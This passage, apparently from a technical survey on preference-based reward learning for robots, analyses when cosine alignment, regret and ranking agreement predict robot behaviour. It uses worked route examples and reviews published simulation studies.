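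| Went by their most important feature that favored one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the option most similar to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The averages cover 300 random decisions with five options each, and both columns are shares of the available reward range. For the worst case, Flanigan and Si searched all pairs of options with features between 0 and 1 for the pair that would lose the user the most reward. As in the derivation above, the learned weights could not favor the better option. Few real decisions would contain such a pair, so the right-hand column describes a possible outcome rather than a typical one. The coin flippers did best on average but second best in the worst case, so the ranking of the learners depends on which column an experimenter reports.

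### Cases in simulated robots

Wilde and Alonso-Mora found high alignment with poor behavior in ordinary planning problems as well as in theory. In their curved-path example, the user weighs path length and jerk equally, at (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are off by the same amount in opposite directions, so both have an alignment of 0.98, but their regrets are 0.08 and 0.52, respectively. By the limit above, the path with a regret of 0.52 must be at least 3.75 units from the best path in feature space.

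A larger set of simulations, which compared pairs of random weight vectors without running a learner, produced more severe cases. The robot again drove along curves, with closeness to people as a third feature. For one user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than 0.25 in normalized relative reward in two tasks. For another user, reward in three tasks also generally stayed low until the alignment was very high.

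These cases are less dramatic than they sound, for two reasons. The weights came from the box [0,1]³, so a learner scores an alignment of about 0.9 before it asks any questions, and 0.95 is only a modest improvement. Normalization can also make a small loss look large. If it sets the worst estimate in a task to 0, a score below 0.25 means that the path was among the worst that any of the sampled weights produced, but the user might lose little in a task where all paths are fairly good. Alignment is still a poor predictor of behavior, since the same 0.95 went with nearly optimal behavior in other tasks.

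### Warning signs

An experimenter can often see in advance that a task is risky, because the true weights and many of the trajectories are available in simulation. One sign is a pair of trajectories that are very different but have nearly the same true reward. The limit on regret, rearranged, gives the smallest angular error that can make the robot prefer the worse one:

sin(angle) = gap in true reward / (‖w*‖ × feature distance).

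| Pair | Gap in true reward | Feature distance | Smallest error that can swap them |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | 7 | 1.4 | 81.9° |
| S and F | 15 | 26.2 | 6.6° |
| U and F | 1 | 26.4 | 0.4° |

The easiest pair to swap is U and F, but swapping them reduces the user's reward by only 1. S and F are the more dangerous pair because their rewards differ by 15, which is small compared with the largest possible difference between two trajectories that far apart (5 × 26.2 = 131) but large compared with the other rewards in the task.

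Another sign is large reward terms that nearly cancel, such as the gain for time and the loss for clearance in F's true reward. Raising the weight on time from 3 to 3.8 adds 16.8 to F's score and only 1.6 to S's, which ranks F first. Since the zero point of a feature is often arbitrary, it is safer to look for cancellation in the reward difference between a trajectory and the best one. The terms of this difference are −57 and 72 between S and F, and 3 and 4 between S and T, where nothing cancels.

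Rare but extreme options are harder to notice. If F were available in only one task in a hundred and the robot took S in all the others, the near estimate's average regret would be 0.15, which looks harmless. The learner may also have had no chance to correct its error, since questions about only S, T, U and V, for example, would have given it no information about the exchange rate between time and clearance. The planner, however, searches every route in the task, so it would find F the first time that route was open. An easy check, at least in simulation, is to rotate the true weight vector by the learner's typical angular error in several directions, plan again each time and record the largest regret. For the tray user, the robot stays on S after an 8.1° rotation toward clearance but switches to F after the same rotation toward time.

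## Low alignment with optimal behavior

The far estimate is 55.3° from the tray user's true weights and has the wrong sign on time saved, yet the robot that follows it takes S, the route this user likes best. This happens because a trajectory stays the best choice over a range of weight directions, and that range can be wide.

### The cone of weights that choose S

S is the best route when it beats each of the other four. Subtracting features gives one condition on the weights per rival:

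- S beats T when w₁ + w₂ > 0. U and V give the same condition, multiplied by 2 and 3.
- S beats F when −19w₁ + 18w₂ > 0.

A weight vector has an angle of 0° if the user cares only about time and 90° if the user cares only about clearance. The first condition holds from −45° to 135° and the second from 46.6° to 226.6°, so S is best from 46.6° to 135°. The true weights are at 53.1°, near the lower end of this range, so an error of 7° toward time changes the robot's route. An error of 80° in the other direction doesn't change it, even though the alignment is then only 0.17. The far estimate, at 108.4°, is well inside the range.

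| Route | Directions for which it is best | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|
| S | 46.6° to 135° | 25% |
| V | 135° to 235.7° | 28% |
| F | 235.7° to 406.6° (that is, 46.6°) | 47% |
| T and U | only 135°, where they tie with S and V | 0% |

With more features, each range becomes a cone with its tip at the origin and one flat side for each competing route that bounds it. If S is best under two weight vectors, it is also best under their sum, because the inequalities add. So if every sample from a learner's posterior lies in the cone for S, the posterior mean does too. The learner can then be certain that S is the best route while still being very unsure about the weights.

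A cone has width only where the set of reachable features has a corner. The round table from the previous section has no corners, so any misalignment there lowers the true reward.

Cones can make alignment and regret move in opposite directions during a single run. Suppose the tray user answers without error and the learner starts with a uniform prior over all directions. Each answer rules out some directions, and the posterior mean points along the middle of the remaining ones.

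| Answer | Directions left | Alignment of the mean | Route taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S over T | −45° to 135° | 0.990 | F | 15 |
| S over F | 46.6° to 135° | 0.79 | S | 0 |
| F over V | 46.6° to 55.7° | 0.999 | S | 0 |

After one answer, the learned weights point in the same direction as the near estimate, (1, 1), and the regret is 15. The second answer reduces the regret to zero and lowers the alignment by 0.2. The third raises the alignment almost to 1, but it compares two routes that the robot won't take in this room.

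Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, built a learner around equivalence regions. Each region is the set of all weights for which the same path is optimal. Their robot drives through an industrial facility where an operator has marked roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, and the learner must learn how much each mark matters. The regions vary drastically in size, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of marks, so they sampled the regions instead of listing them all.

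The learner chose questions to rule out as much probability as possible, counted region by region. Another method chose questions to shrink the total volume of plausible weights. In 180 simulated trials, 70% of runs with the first method converged within 30 questions, compared with 40% with the second. Wilde and colleagues explained that the second method's questions often removed a lot of volume without changing the regions' probabilities much.

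Regions also give a learner a natural stopping point. The algorithm in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) stops when all the remaining weights lead to the same path, because the user could not tell them apart. In the tray room, it could stop after the second answer, when the alignment is 0.79.

### Driver and other simulated robots

The tray robot has only five routes, so many weight vectors lead to the same one. A robot with continuous controls could in principle change its behavior a little with every change in the weights. Wilde and colleagues tested this in Driver in their 2020 paper on maximum regret. They drew 3,000 weight vectors uniformly at random and computed each one's rescaled weight error and path error against a simulated user. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors fell into a nearly discrete set of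 values, even though steering and acceleration are continuous. Large groups of different weights apparently led to the same drive, or to drives that were equally good for this user.

A group of weights can share a large path error as easily as a small one, so the histogram doesn't show that most wrong weights are harmless. The planner may also explain part of the pattern. If it fell back on stored paths here, as it did in the paper's experiments, many weights could have led to the same path.

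That doubt doesn't apply to the same paper's mobile robot, because its planner always found the best path. Its learned weights could still stay poor while the path error fell to zero. The robot had 19 weights, one for travel time and one for each of 18 marked areas. The sets of paths that the group sampled in advance held only 5 to 32 paths for each pair of start and goal.

*MAPL* (2026), a study of robot locomotion, reports something similar for rewards that aren't a plain sum of hand-named features. The reward combined preference scores for velocity, stability and smoothness, each with its own weight. Large weights on velocity or stability led to similarly high returns even when the weights differed considerably in size, while large weights on smoothness led to low returns. Returns depended on giving the more influential criteria relatively larger weights. Different gaits can earn similar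 returns, so this is weaker evidence of identical behavior than the path counts.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues measured both cosine similarity and regret for a robot that learned from demonstrations. When the simulated demonstrators had little expertise, the learned weights were less similar to the true ones, yet the regret was near 0. The group suggested that different preferences had produced the same behavior. The low regret could also come from their measure, which compares the values of states under the true and learned weights. These values include a bonus for random behavior that grows as expertise falls. For the least expert users, the bonus can reach 6.9 or more per step while no weight exceeds 1, so it probably outweighs the differences between the weights.

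Another result is harder to explain this way because it also holds for the experts, whose bonus is tiny. At every level of expertise, regret was near 0 after about 10 demonstrations, while cosine similarity kept improving until about 15.

### Features that don't affect the choice

Corners explain why small changes in the weights often don't change behavior. Very large errors in the weights can also be harmless, but for more specific reasons that an experimenter can look for in the features.

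Alignment can be low even when the robot behaves optimally if a feature hardly varies between the options. Suppose the tray robot gets a third feature, quietness, and the whole room is carpeted, so all five routes are equally quiet. A user with weights (3, 4, 12) cares most about quietness, but their answers don't depend on its weight, so the learner can't infer it. With a prior that treats positive and negative weights alike, the estimate for quietness stays at 0. Even if the learner gets the other two weights exactly right, its alignment is 25/(5 × 13) = 0.38, and more questions won't raise it. The regret is still zero because quietness doesn't affect which route is best.

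If quietness varied by 0.05 across the routes, the missing weight of 12 would change the reward difference between two routes by at most 0.6. S leads the next-best route by 7, so the robot would still choose S. Some features matter only for a few unusual trajectories. Ellis and colleagues pointed out that the standard way of choosing informative questions treats all weights as equally important, even those that affect hardly any comparisons.

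Without F, the tray robot's two features rise and fall together, so only the sum of the two weights matters. The vectors (3, 4), (7, 0) and (10, −3) all score S exactly 7 above T, although the alignment between the first and the last is only 0.34. The same problem occurs in regression, where weight can shift between the coefficients of two correlated variables without changing the predictions. The extended version of Driver probably has it too, because its features include lateral movement, lateral acceleration and angular acceleration, and a car that swerves more will usually score higher on all three.

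Two weight vectors can have low alignment and still lead to the same choice when one option is best on every feature. Suppose the tray robot finds a route that saves 22 units of time and has a clearance of 2, beating the other five routes on both features. Every user who values both time savings and clearance would choose it, whatever the relative weights. A user who cares only about time, (1, 0), and one who cares only about clearance, (0, 1), would also both choose it, even though their alignment is 0. The learner only needs the signs of the weights to find this route. The far estimate would miss it because its sign on time is wrong. In the industrial facility, such an option would be a path that is both the fastest and free of violations.

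When features are constant or vary together, the covariance-weighted correlation from the section on ranking agreement still gives a perfect score to weights that order all the trajectories correctly. Plain alignment penalizes the learner for errors in the weights that the data could not have corrected.

### When comparisons can reveal the weights

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) showed when a learner can recover the weights given enough comparisons. They assumed that the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the signs are known in advance, and that every feature lies between 0 and 1. They studied two goals. The first is to predict new comparisons, with error measured as the share of new pairs that the learned and true weights order differently. The second is to recover the weights, with error based on the distance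 between the two vectors.

In their passive setting, pairs arrive at random from some fixed source that the learner can't control. If the user never errs, prediction is learnable whatever the source. The number of comparisons needed is on the order of

(m + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where m is the number of features, ε the share of errors allowed and δ the chance of missing that target. Halving the allowed error roughly doubles the number of comparisons. The guarantee covers only new pairs from the same source as the training pairs.

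Recovering the weights can be impossible under the same conditions. The proof uses a source that only produces pairs in which one option scores higher on every feature. All users with nonnegative weights choose the same option in each pair, so the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit any number of answers equally well. These vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate must be at least √2/2 from one of them. Yet any nonnegative estimate predicts every new pair from this source correctly.

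Noise in the user's answers makes prediction harder, and for some sources of pairs the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. The proof relies on pairs whose rewards are almost equal, where the user's answers are close to coin flips. Choosing the worse option in such a pair would barely reduce the user's reward, so the result is more relevant to prediction accuracy than to regret. Ge and colleagues showed that prediction becomes efficient again if the source spreads its pairs out and does not produce too many extreme ones. Their result also requires a condition on the noise, which the logistic model satisfies.

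But noise can also help recover the weights, though only if the learner knows exactly how it works. Take a pair in which A beats B by 2 units of time and 1 of clearance. A user who never errs always picks A, whether they care about time, clearance or both. Under the logistic model, a user who cares only about time picks A 88% of the time, one who cares only about clearance picks it 73% of the time, and the tray user, with weights rescaled to add up to 1, picks it 81% of the time. The learner can therefore use how often a user picks B to estimate the weights.

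For a known noise model that meets a mathematical condition, Ge and colleagues proved that the standard maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the true weights at the rate

√((m + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons. The result extends earlier work on the logistic model. It measures the error with the covariance of the feature differences, so it ignores errors in directions where the pairs don't differ. To turn it into a guarantee on the weights themselves, the pairs must vary enough in every direction. A constant feature breaks this condition, and so do features that move in lockstep. With comparisons among S, T, U and V alone, the estimate could be off by any amount along (1, −1).

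### Choosing the questions

An active learner picks its own pairs, and Ge and colleagues proved that it can recover the weights efficiently. If the user never errs, each answer can halve the range of possible weights. Suppose the tray user's weights are (t, 1 − t), where the true t is 0.429. The user first refuses to give up one unit of clearance for one unit of time, so t is below 0.5. The user then accepts three units of time for one of clearance, so t is above 0.25. After ten answers, the range is less than 0.001 wide. With more features, the learner repeats the search along each remaining dimension, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. For four features and a distance of 0.01 from the true weights, perfect halving would take about 21 questions.

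With a noisy user, the learner asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, the weights must be close to the point where the user is indifferent, which is also useful information. Ge and colleagues proved that the total number of questions stays polynomial for logistic noise, but it can still be large. For four features and a distance of 0.1, their formula assumes that the hardest questions get the right answer only 51.4% of the time. The number of repetitions then scales with 1/0.0144², or about 4,800 before any constants, which is practical only with a simulated user.

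A bigger obstacle for robots is that the proofs assume the learner can construct a pair with any feature difference, but a robot can only show trajectories it can carry out. In the tray room, only the four pairs that include F involve a tradeoff, and they test whether t is above or below 0.405, 0.432, 0.459 and 0.486. Even if the user answers all four without error, the learner can only conclude that t lies between 0.405 and 0.432. The learner can't ask about quietness at all on a carpeted floor. The route depends only on whether t is below 0.486, so a single question about S and F is enough to determine it.

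### When low alignment still matters

Low alignment is a problem if people read the learned weights as a description of what the user wants. They would conclude from the far estimate that this user dislikes saving time, and from the learned weight for quietness that the user doesn't care about noise. Both conclusions are false, and the robot's behavior wouldn't reveal the mistake. The same caution applies to comparing people by their learned weights, as in the study of ten drivers in the first section.

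One remedy is to report the range of weights that produce the same behavior. If the weight on clearance is 4, the tray robot takes S for any weight on time between −4 and 3.8, so its route doesn't even determine the sign of the weight on time.

Low alignment also matters if the task will change, because each task divides the weights into cones differently. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) maps the weights that remain possible for several sampled layouts. In one layout, as the amount of feedback grew, the range of possible weights left by pairwise comparisons narrowed toward that left by demonstrations, while corrections and emergency stops left much wider ranges. A perfect demonstration shows only that the weights lie in the cone for that behavior, so repeating it in the same layout adds nothing. A demonstration in a second layout can narrow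 the range further, because the weights have to lie in both cones.

The danger is greatest for features that were constant during learning. If the tray robot moves from the carpeted room to a building with tiled corridors, some routes will be much louder than others, and a robot with a weight of 0 on quietness will ignore what this user cares about most. Ellis and colleagues designed their method for such moves. It scores possible questions by how well the answers would determine the ranking of trajectories in the new setting, so the designer has to know in advance what those trajectories will look like.

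## How well each measure predicts behavior in the same task and in new ones

Suppose the tray robot will work in three rooms, and which of the two learners does better depends on the room. The first room has the familiar routes S, T, U, V and F. In the second, F is closed. In the third, F is also closed, but the robot can take a detour, G, which is 8 units slower than the reference run and keeps the same distance from people as that run. G's features are (−8, 0), so its true reward is −24, the lowest available.

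| Routes open | Near estimate takes | Regret | τ | Far estimate takes | Regret | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, T, U, V, F | F | 15 | 0.4 | S | 0 | 0.8 |
| S, T, U, V | S | 0 | 1 | S | 0 | 1 |
| S, T, U, V, G | S | 0 | 1 | G | 34 | 0.2 |

The far estimate has a negative weight on time saved, so it rewards slowness and gives G a score of 8 and S a score of 1. The near estimate gives G a score of −8, and a robot using it chooses S.

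Alignment is 0.990 for the near estimate and 0.569 for the far one in every room, so it always ranks the near estimate higher, although that estimate does worse in the first room and better in the third. Regret and tau correctly describe the room in which the experimenter computes them but can mislead about other rooms. An experimenter who tested only in the first room would pick the far estimate and then lose 34 in the third. A test in the second room would reveal almost nothing, because the robot takes S there under any weights with a positive sum, including vectors up to 98° from the true ones.

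The near estimate's error matters in rooms with F and the far estimate's error matters in rooms with G, so which learner is better overall depends on how common each kind of room is in the building. If no room has both F and G, the near estimate has the lower average regret when rooms with G are more than 0.44 times as common as rooms with F.

### The curved-path example with two goals

Wilde and Alonso-Mora found the same kind of reversal when they gave the robot in their curved-path example a second goal. The robot drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, which are curves made of straight lines and circular arcs for a vehicle that can't turn on the spot. The planner can vary the turning radius within bounds. In this table, the first column of regrets repeats the first-goal values given earlier, and the second shows the regrets for the same weights with the new goal.

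| Learned weights (length, jerk) | Alignment | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Alignment and mean squared error don't distinguish between the two estimates for either goal. Regret does, but it ranks them in opposite orders for the two goals, so an experimenter who trained on the first goal and tested on the second would choose the estimate that does worse in testing. Over both goals together, the first estimate has a regret of 0.25 and the second 0.52.

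The published table has two errors, neither of which affects the argument. For the second goal, it lists a relative reward of .1 for the estimate (0.6, 0.4). The correct value must be 1, because the path's reward of −3.39 equals the best available and its regret is 0. The table also lists a mean squared error of .01 for the true weights compared with themselves, which must be 0.

### No guarantee from a training task

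Theorem 2 in the same paper generalizes the example. If an estimate's relative reward in a training task is at least δ, for some δ below 1, then there are test tasks in which the best lower bound on its relative reward is 0. Theorem 1, described earlier, is the corresponding result for alignment.

The far estimate has a relative reward of 1 in the first tray room, but it can do much worse in a new room. Suppose the new room has two routes. The first saves 10 units of time and has a clearance of 1, for a true reward of 34. The second saves no time and has a clearance of 0.25, for a true reward of 1. The far estimate scores them at −7 and 0.75, so the robot takes the second route, and the estimate's relative reward is 1/34, or about 0.03. If the first route saved 100 units of time and had a clearance of 10, the relative reward would be about 0.003.

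When the size of the tasks is limited, angular error predicts behavior in new tasks better than regret in the training task does, although the two theorems make the measures look equally bad. The limit on regret derived earlier applies to every task, and it grows with the angular error and the distance between trajectories. In a building where no two routes are more than 10 units apart, the near estimate can lose at most 7.1 in any room, and the far estimate can lose up to 41. Zero regret in one training room doesn't limit the regret in another, as the second tray room shows.

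### How alignment relates to reward for random weights

Worst cases don't show what usually happens. The simulations with random weights that Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran, mentioned earlier for their extreme cases, covered three planning problems:

- Dubins, a mobile robot on curved paths, with path length, jerk and closeness to people as features
- Driver, with its usual four features
- Server, a robot arm that serves drinks, with eight features for the choice of drink and for how the arm moves over a plate and a stove

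Each problem used 100 weight vectors drawn uniformly from [0,1]^n. The simulated users were picked from these 100, and all 100 served as estimates of each user's weights. No weights were learned. The estimates included each user's own weights, so one was always exactly right.

For every combination of a user and a task, they computed the alignment and relative reward of each estimate, then the correlation between the two. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear trend. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it is 1 whenever higher alignment always means higher reward, even if the relationship is curved. They repeated this with 40 random seeds, which gave 1,000 user-task combinations per problem.

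They also plotted five users in five tasks. They announce five categories of plot but list only four.

| Pattern | What the plot looks like | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately linear | Reward rises steadily with alignment | Driver, users 2 and 4 in four of the five tasks |
| Underestimate | Most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 earn nearly the best reward | Driver, users 3 and 5 in four of the five tasks |
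| Overestimate | Reward rises steeply only at high alignment, and is mostly low before that | Dubins, user 4 in three of the five tasks |
| Unstructured | Little or no relation | Various tasks |

The geometry in the last two sections probably explains each pattern. When the set of reachable features is round, reward is exactly linear in alignment. When a user's weights lie deep inside a wide cone, almost any estimate yields the best trajectory, so alignment underestimates performance. When the cone is narrow and the trajectories around it are much worse, alignment overestimates performance, as in the cases where an alignment of 0.95 went with a poor path. For a user near the edge of a cone, like the tray user in the first room, the plot is unstructured because an error in one direction lowers the reward and an equal error in the other does not.

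The next table gives mean correlations, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns come from a second experiment, which used an estimate's relative reward in one task to predict its relative reward in others.

| Problem | Alignment and reward, Pearson | Alignment and reward, Spearman | Training and test reward, Pearson | Training and test reward, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins | 0.41 (0.28) | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.44 (0.23) | 0.45 (0.26) |
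| Driver | 0.45 (0.32) | 0.56 (0.23) | 0.48 (0.25) | 0.76 (0.19) |
| Server | 0.45 (0.18) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.80 (0.26) | 0.80 (0.28) |

A Pearson correlation of 0.45 means a linear fit explains about a fifth of the variation in reward. The correlation between alignment and reward also varied widely in Driver, from −0.39 to 0.96, so for some users in some tasks, better-aligned estimates tended to get lower reward.

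When estimates for the tray user are drawn from [0,1]² and used to plan in the first room, about 47% lead to S and have an average alignment of 0.95. The other 53% lead to F and average 0.87. Higher alignment goes with better behavior, but the correlation is only 0.42. The estimate (0, 1), which ignores time completely, has an alignment of 0.8 and leads to S, while the near estimate has an alignment of 0.990 and leads to F.

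The correlation is low partly because the box contains no badly wrong estimates. If the tray estimates come from all directions, many of them lead to V, the worst route, and the correlation rises to 0.65. The study therefore measures how well alignment separates estimates that all have the right signs. That is a fair test for a learner that starts with a box prior, but it is less informative about a learner that must first find the signs.

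Random estimates also differ from learned ones. A learner's questions tend to correct the errors that affect choices among the trajectories it shows and leave other errors in place. The remaining errors depend on the training task, and uniform draws don't reproduce that dependence. Using random estimates does keep the results from depending on one method of choosing questions.

### Predicting the reward in a new task

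Alignment is the same in every task, so its correlation with reward in any task also shows how well it predicts reward in new ones, and the two halves of the table can be compared directly. For Dubins, training reward predicts test reward about as well as alignment does, though slightly worse by rank. For Server, training reward is a much better predictor than alignment. Wilde and Alonso-Mora concluded that high training reward doesn't necessarily carry over to new tasks. They noted that Server is an exception on average, but that its individual correlations vary widely, from −0.21 to 1.00.

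The paper describes the training-to-test correlations as weak for both Dubins and Driver. The Pearson correlation for Driver, 0.48, supports this, but the Spearman correlation is 0.76, with a median of 0.83. Estimates that did better in one Driver task usually did better in another, though not in proportion. The Pearson correlation may be lower partly because some tasks were easy. In two of the five plotted Driver tasks, almost every estimate was close to optimal for four of the five users. When nearly all the rewards are close together, a few poor estimates can dominate a Pearson correlation.

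The paper doesn't explain why Server behaves differently, but the choice of drink is a plausible cause. If the same drinks are available in every task, an estimate that leads to the wrong choice will lose reward in all of them, wherever the plate and stove are.

In an earlier study, a 2020 paper on maximum regret, Wilde and colleagues got a far more favorable result for reward-based scores. They drew 40 simulated users, generated 200 estimates of each user's weights, and computed each estimate's rescaled weight error and path error in training. In Driver, they trained in one traffic scene and tested in five others that differed only in where the human-driven car started. The test score was always the path error.

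| Test bed | Training path error and test path error | Weight error and test path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Extended Driver | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot | no correlation | no correlation |

The figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely data follow a straight line. When the weight error was between 0 and 0.01 (an alignment of at least 0.98), the test path error was 0, so the robot drove optimally in the new scenes. Above 0.01, test errors varied widely. A straight line fits this pattern badly, and the paper gives no rank correlations, so the correlation of 0.28 may understate how well weight error predicts test path error.

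The mobile robot's result follows from its features, since nearly all of its weights belong to particular marked areas. Its training and test tasks have different start and goal points, and a route across one side of the building gives no evidence about the areas on the other side. Wilde and colleagues called such features local and concluded that they may not allow any prediction.

Weight error fails there for a related reason. It combines the errors in all 19 weights, while a given route may depend on only a few. If the squared errors varied independently with equal variance, and only three affected the route, the total would have a correlation of √(3/19), or about 0.40, with the sum of those three. Since regret also changes in jumps, the correlation with path error would probably be lower still.

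### Why the two studies disagree about Driver

The Pearson correlation between training and test scores was 0.92 in the 2020 study and 0.48 in the later one, although both used Driver and shared an author. The studies differed in at least four ways that could have contributed to this gap.

The tasks in 2020 were very similar. Moving the other car directly changes only one of Driver's four features, and the preferences for staying in a lane, keeping a certain speed and driving straight matter in much the same way wherever that car starts. Wilde and Alonso-Mora generated their tasks at random, though their main text doesn't describe how the Driver tasks differed from one another.

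The 2020 study drew its users' weights from the unit sphere, so a weight could be negative. The paper doesn't report how it generated the 200 estimates for each user. If they also had mixed signs, many would have had the wrong sign on some weight. A car with the wrong sign on its lane weight drives badly in every scene, so its training and test errors are linked. The later study allowed only positive weights, so its estimates could only be wrong about the weights' relative sizes. Such errors matter in some tasks and not in others, as with F in the tray rooms.

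This explains only half of the difference. Drawing from the whole sphere should also help alignment, as it did in the tray calculation, but the weight error's correlation was 0.28 in 2020, compared with 0.45 in the later study.

The way the studies combined users could explain both results. The later study computed a separate correlation for each user and task, then averaged them. The 2020 paper gives one correlation per test bed, apparently over all users together. Path error is a ratio, so a user whose best available reward is close to zero can have very large path errors in every scene. This alone makes training and test path errors correlate across users, and weight error can't capture this effect.

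Suppose two users each have estimates with weight errors spread evenly from 0 to 1. Path error is proportional to weight error and is the same in training and testing, but for a given weight error it is ten times as large for the second user. For either user alone, weight error and training path error both predict test path error perfectly. When the two users are combined, training path error still has a correlation of 1 with test path error, but weight error's correlation falls to 0.52. It could fall further with 40 users whose scales differ widely.

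The two studies also used different behavioral scores, path error in one and relative reward in the other. Both are ratios to the best available reward, so this probably matters less than how the results were combined. The later study's rank correlation of 0.76 for Driver is unaffected by scale and much closer to the 2020 figure. The Driver evidence therefore favors training reward over alignment for predicting behavior in similar scenes, although the gap is probably smaller than the one between 0.92 and 0.28.

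### Evidence since 2023

No repeat of either study appears to have been published since 2023, though some later work has the necessary data. Dennler and colleagues and Mirenzi and Admoni both recorded alignment and regret for the same learned preferences, but they reported the two scores separately, without using one to predict the other.

In the most similar larger experiment, Skalse and colleagues tested distances between reward functions in small random environments. Each environment had 32 states and 4 actions, and the robot was equally likely to start in any state. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for the group's own distance, which uses the environment's transitions to treat rewards as identical when they rank all policies the same way.

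These figures are far above the 0.41 to 0.45 for alignment, but the settings are hard to compare. Regret in these environments is an average over 32 starting states, and averaging smooths out the jumps that weaken the link between weights and behavior. The experiment also measured each distance and its regret in the same environment, so it doesn't show how well a small distance in one environment predicts regret in another.

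How well such distances predict regret also depends heavily on their exact definition. Skalse and colleagues tried 223 measures in the experiment. When they changed only the rule for measuring the size of a reward vector, from one based on squared entries to one based on the largest entry, EPIC's correlation with regret fell from 0.778 to 0.052.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) learned weights on one grid map and tested them on three new ones with different mixtures of brick, gravel, sand and grass. They measured the percentage of true reward lost, the share of states in which the learned policy chose the right action, and the overlap between the states visited by the learned and optimal policies. They didn't report alignment, so the experiment can't show whether alignment would have predicted these scores.

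The three scores didn't always agree. Among the four comparison methods, the one that trained a policy on the mean of the learner's belief chose the right action most often, in 93% of states, but also lost the most reward, 6.3% on average. The others chose correctly in 92% of states and lost between 4.4% and 4.8% of the reward. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations in reward loss, which were 13 to 17 percentage points, but they illustrate that a policy can make fewer mistakes and still lose more reward. The paper's proposed method lost 0.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, which suggests that most estimates lost no reward and a few lost a lot.

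*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, moved back toward a score that doesn't depend on the planner. It computed the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature vectors, with ranges taken from sampled trajectories. Features are uncorrelated on a full grid, so this score equals the alignment after each feature is rescaled by its range. For the five tray routes, the score is 0.990 for the near estimate and 0.43 for the far one, compared with 0.60 and 0.32 when the correlation is computed over the routes themselves. Most of the grid consists of combinations that no route has, such as F's speed with S's clearance, so the score is a poor guide to which route the robot will take.

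### Ranking agreement as a predictor

In the three tray rooms, the two learners rank in the same order by tau as by regret. Evidence from trained policies is less reassuring. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) describes an experiment in learning one reward for robots with different bodies. For each body, the researchers ranked 400 held-out demonstrations by learned reward and by true reward, then computed Kendall's tau over all 79,800 pairs.

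Two of the methods scored better than two others on tau and on a second accuracy measure, but policies trained on the rewards from the two lower-scoring methods performed far better. Failed training could explain part of this, as in other comparisons of trained policies. Another possible cause is that policies in training reach states that appear in none of the demonstrations, where the reward may be wrong even though it ranks the demonstrations well.

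Researchers have tested the same link in language models, where a reward model scores written responses. The scores can be used to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons and the regret-based performance of the resulting policy. The correlation weakened when the prompts in the accuracy test differed from those in actual use. A new prompt is like a new room for a robot because it changes the available options, so accuracy on the old prompts is a weaker predictor of which response is chosen.

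The same work found that the correlation depended more on the quality of the test responses, meaning their rank among the available ones, than on which model wrote them. This fits the tray example, where adding three routes that nobody would take changed which learner had the higher tau.

### Adjusting an estimate before a new task

Many weights earn the same training reward, so a good training score rarely means that the learned weights are exact. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proposed that the robot replace its estimate with the weights that do equally well in training and have the best worst-case result in the new task.

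For the tray robot, every weight direction from 46.6° to 135° leads to S in the first room. A direction of 90° puts all the weight on clearance. In the third room, the directions in this range up to 95.7° lead to S and the rest lead to G. If the true weights have length 5 and could lie anywhere in the range, the user's loss is at most 31.8 from taking S and 38.0 from taking G, so S is the cautious choice. The far estimate, at 108.4°, leads to G there, so the robot would replace it with a vector such as (0, 1), which still leads to S in the first room and avoids the loss of 34 in the third.

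## Choosing measures when comparing learning methods

Experimenters mostly use these scores to compare learning methods. Two methods may use the same features, simulated users and Bayesian update, and differ only in how they pick the next pair of trajectories to show. The experimenter runs both on many users, plots the average score after each answer, and picks the method with the better curve. Alignment and regret can rank two estimates in opposite orders, so the choice of score can change which method wins. A method that chooses its questions to improve one score also has an advantage on that score.

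### Information gain and maximum regret

Information gain favors the question whose answer should tell the learner the most about the weights. In the form that Bıyık and colleagues gave it, the score of a question is

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer, and the second is small when every plausible user would be sure of it. In the example from the first section, the learner considers only (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), each with probability 0.5. Asking about S and T would gain only 0.05 bits, compared with 0.86 bits for S and F, the pair on which the two kinds of user usually disagree.

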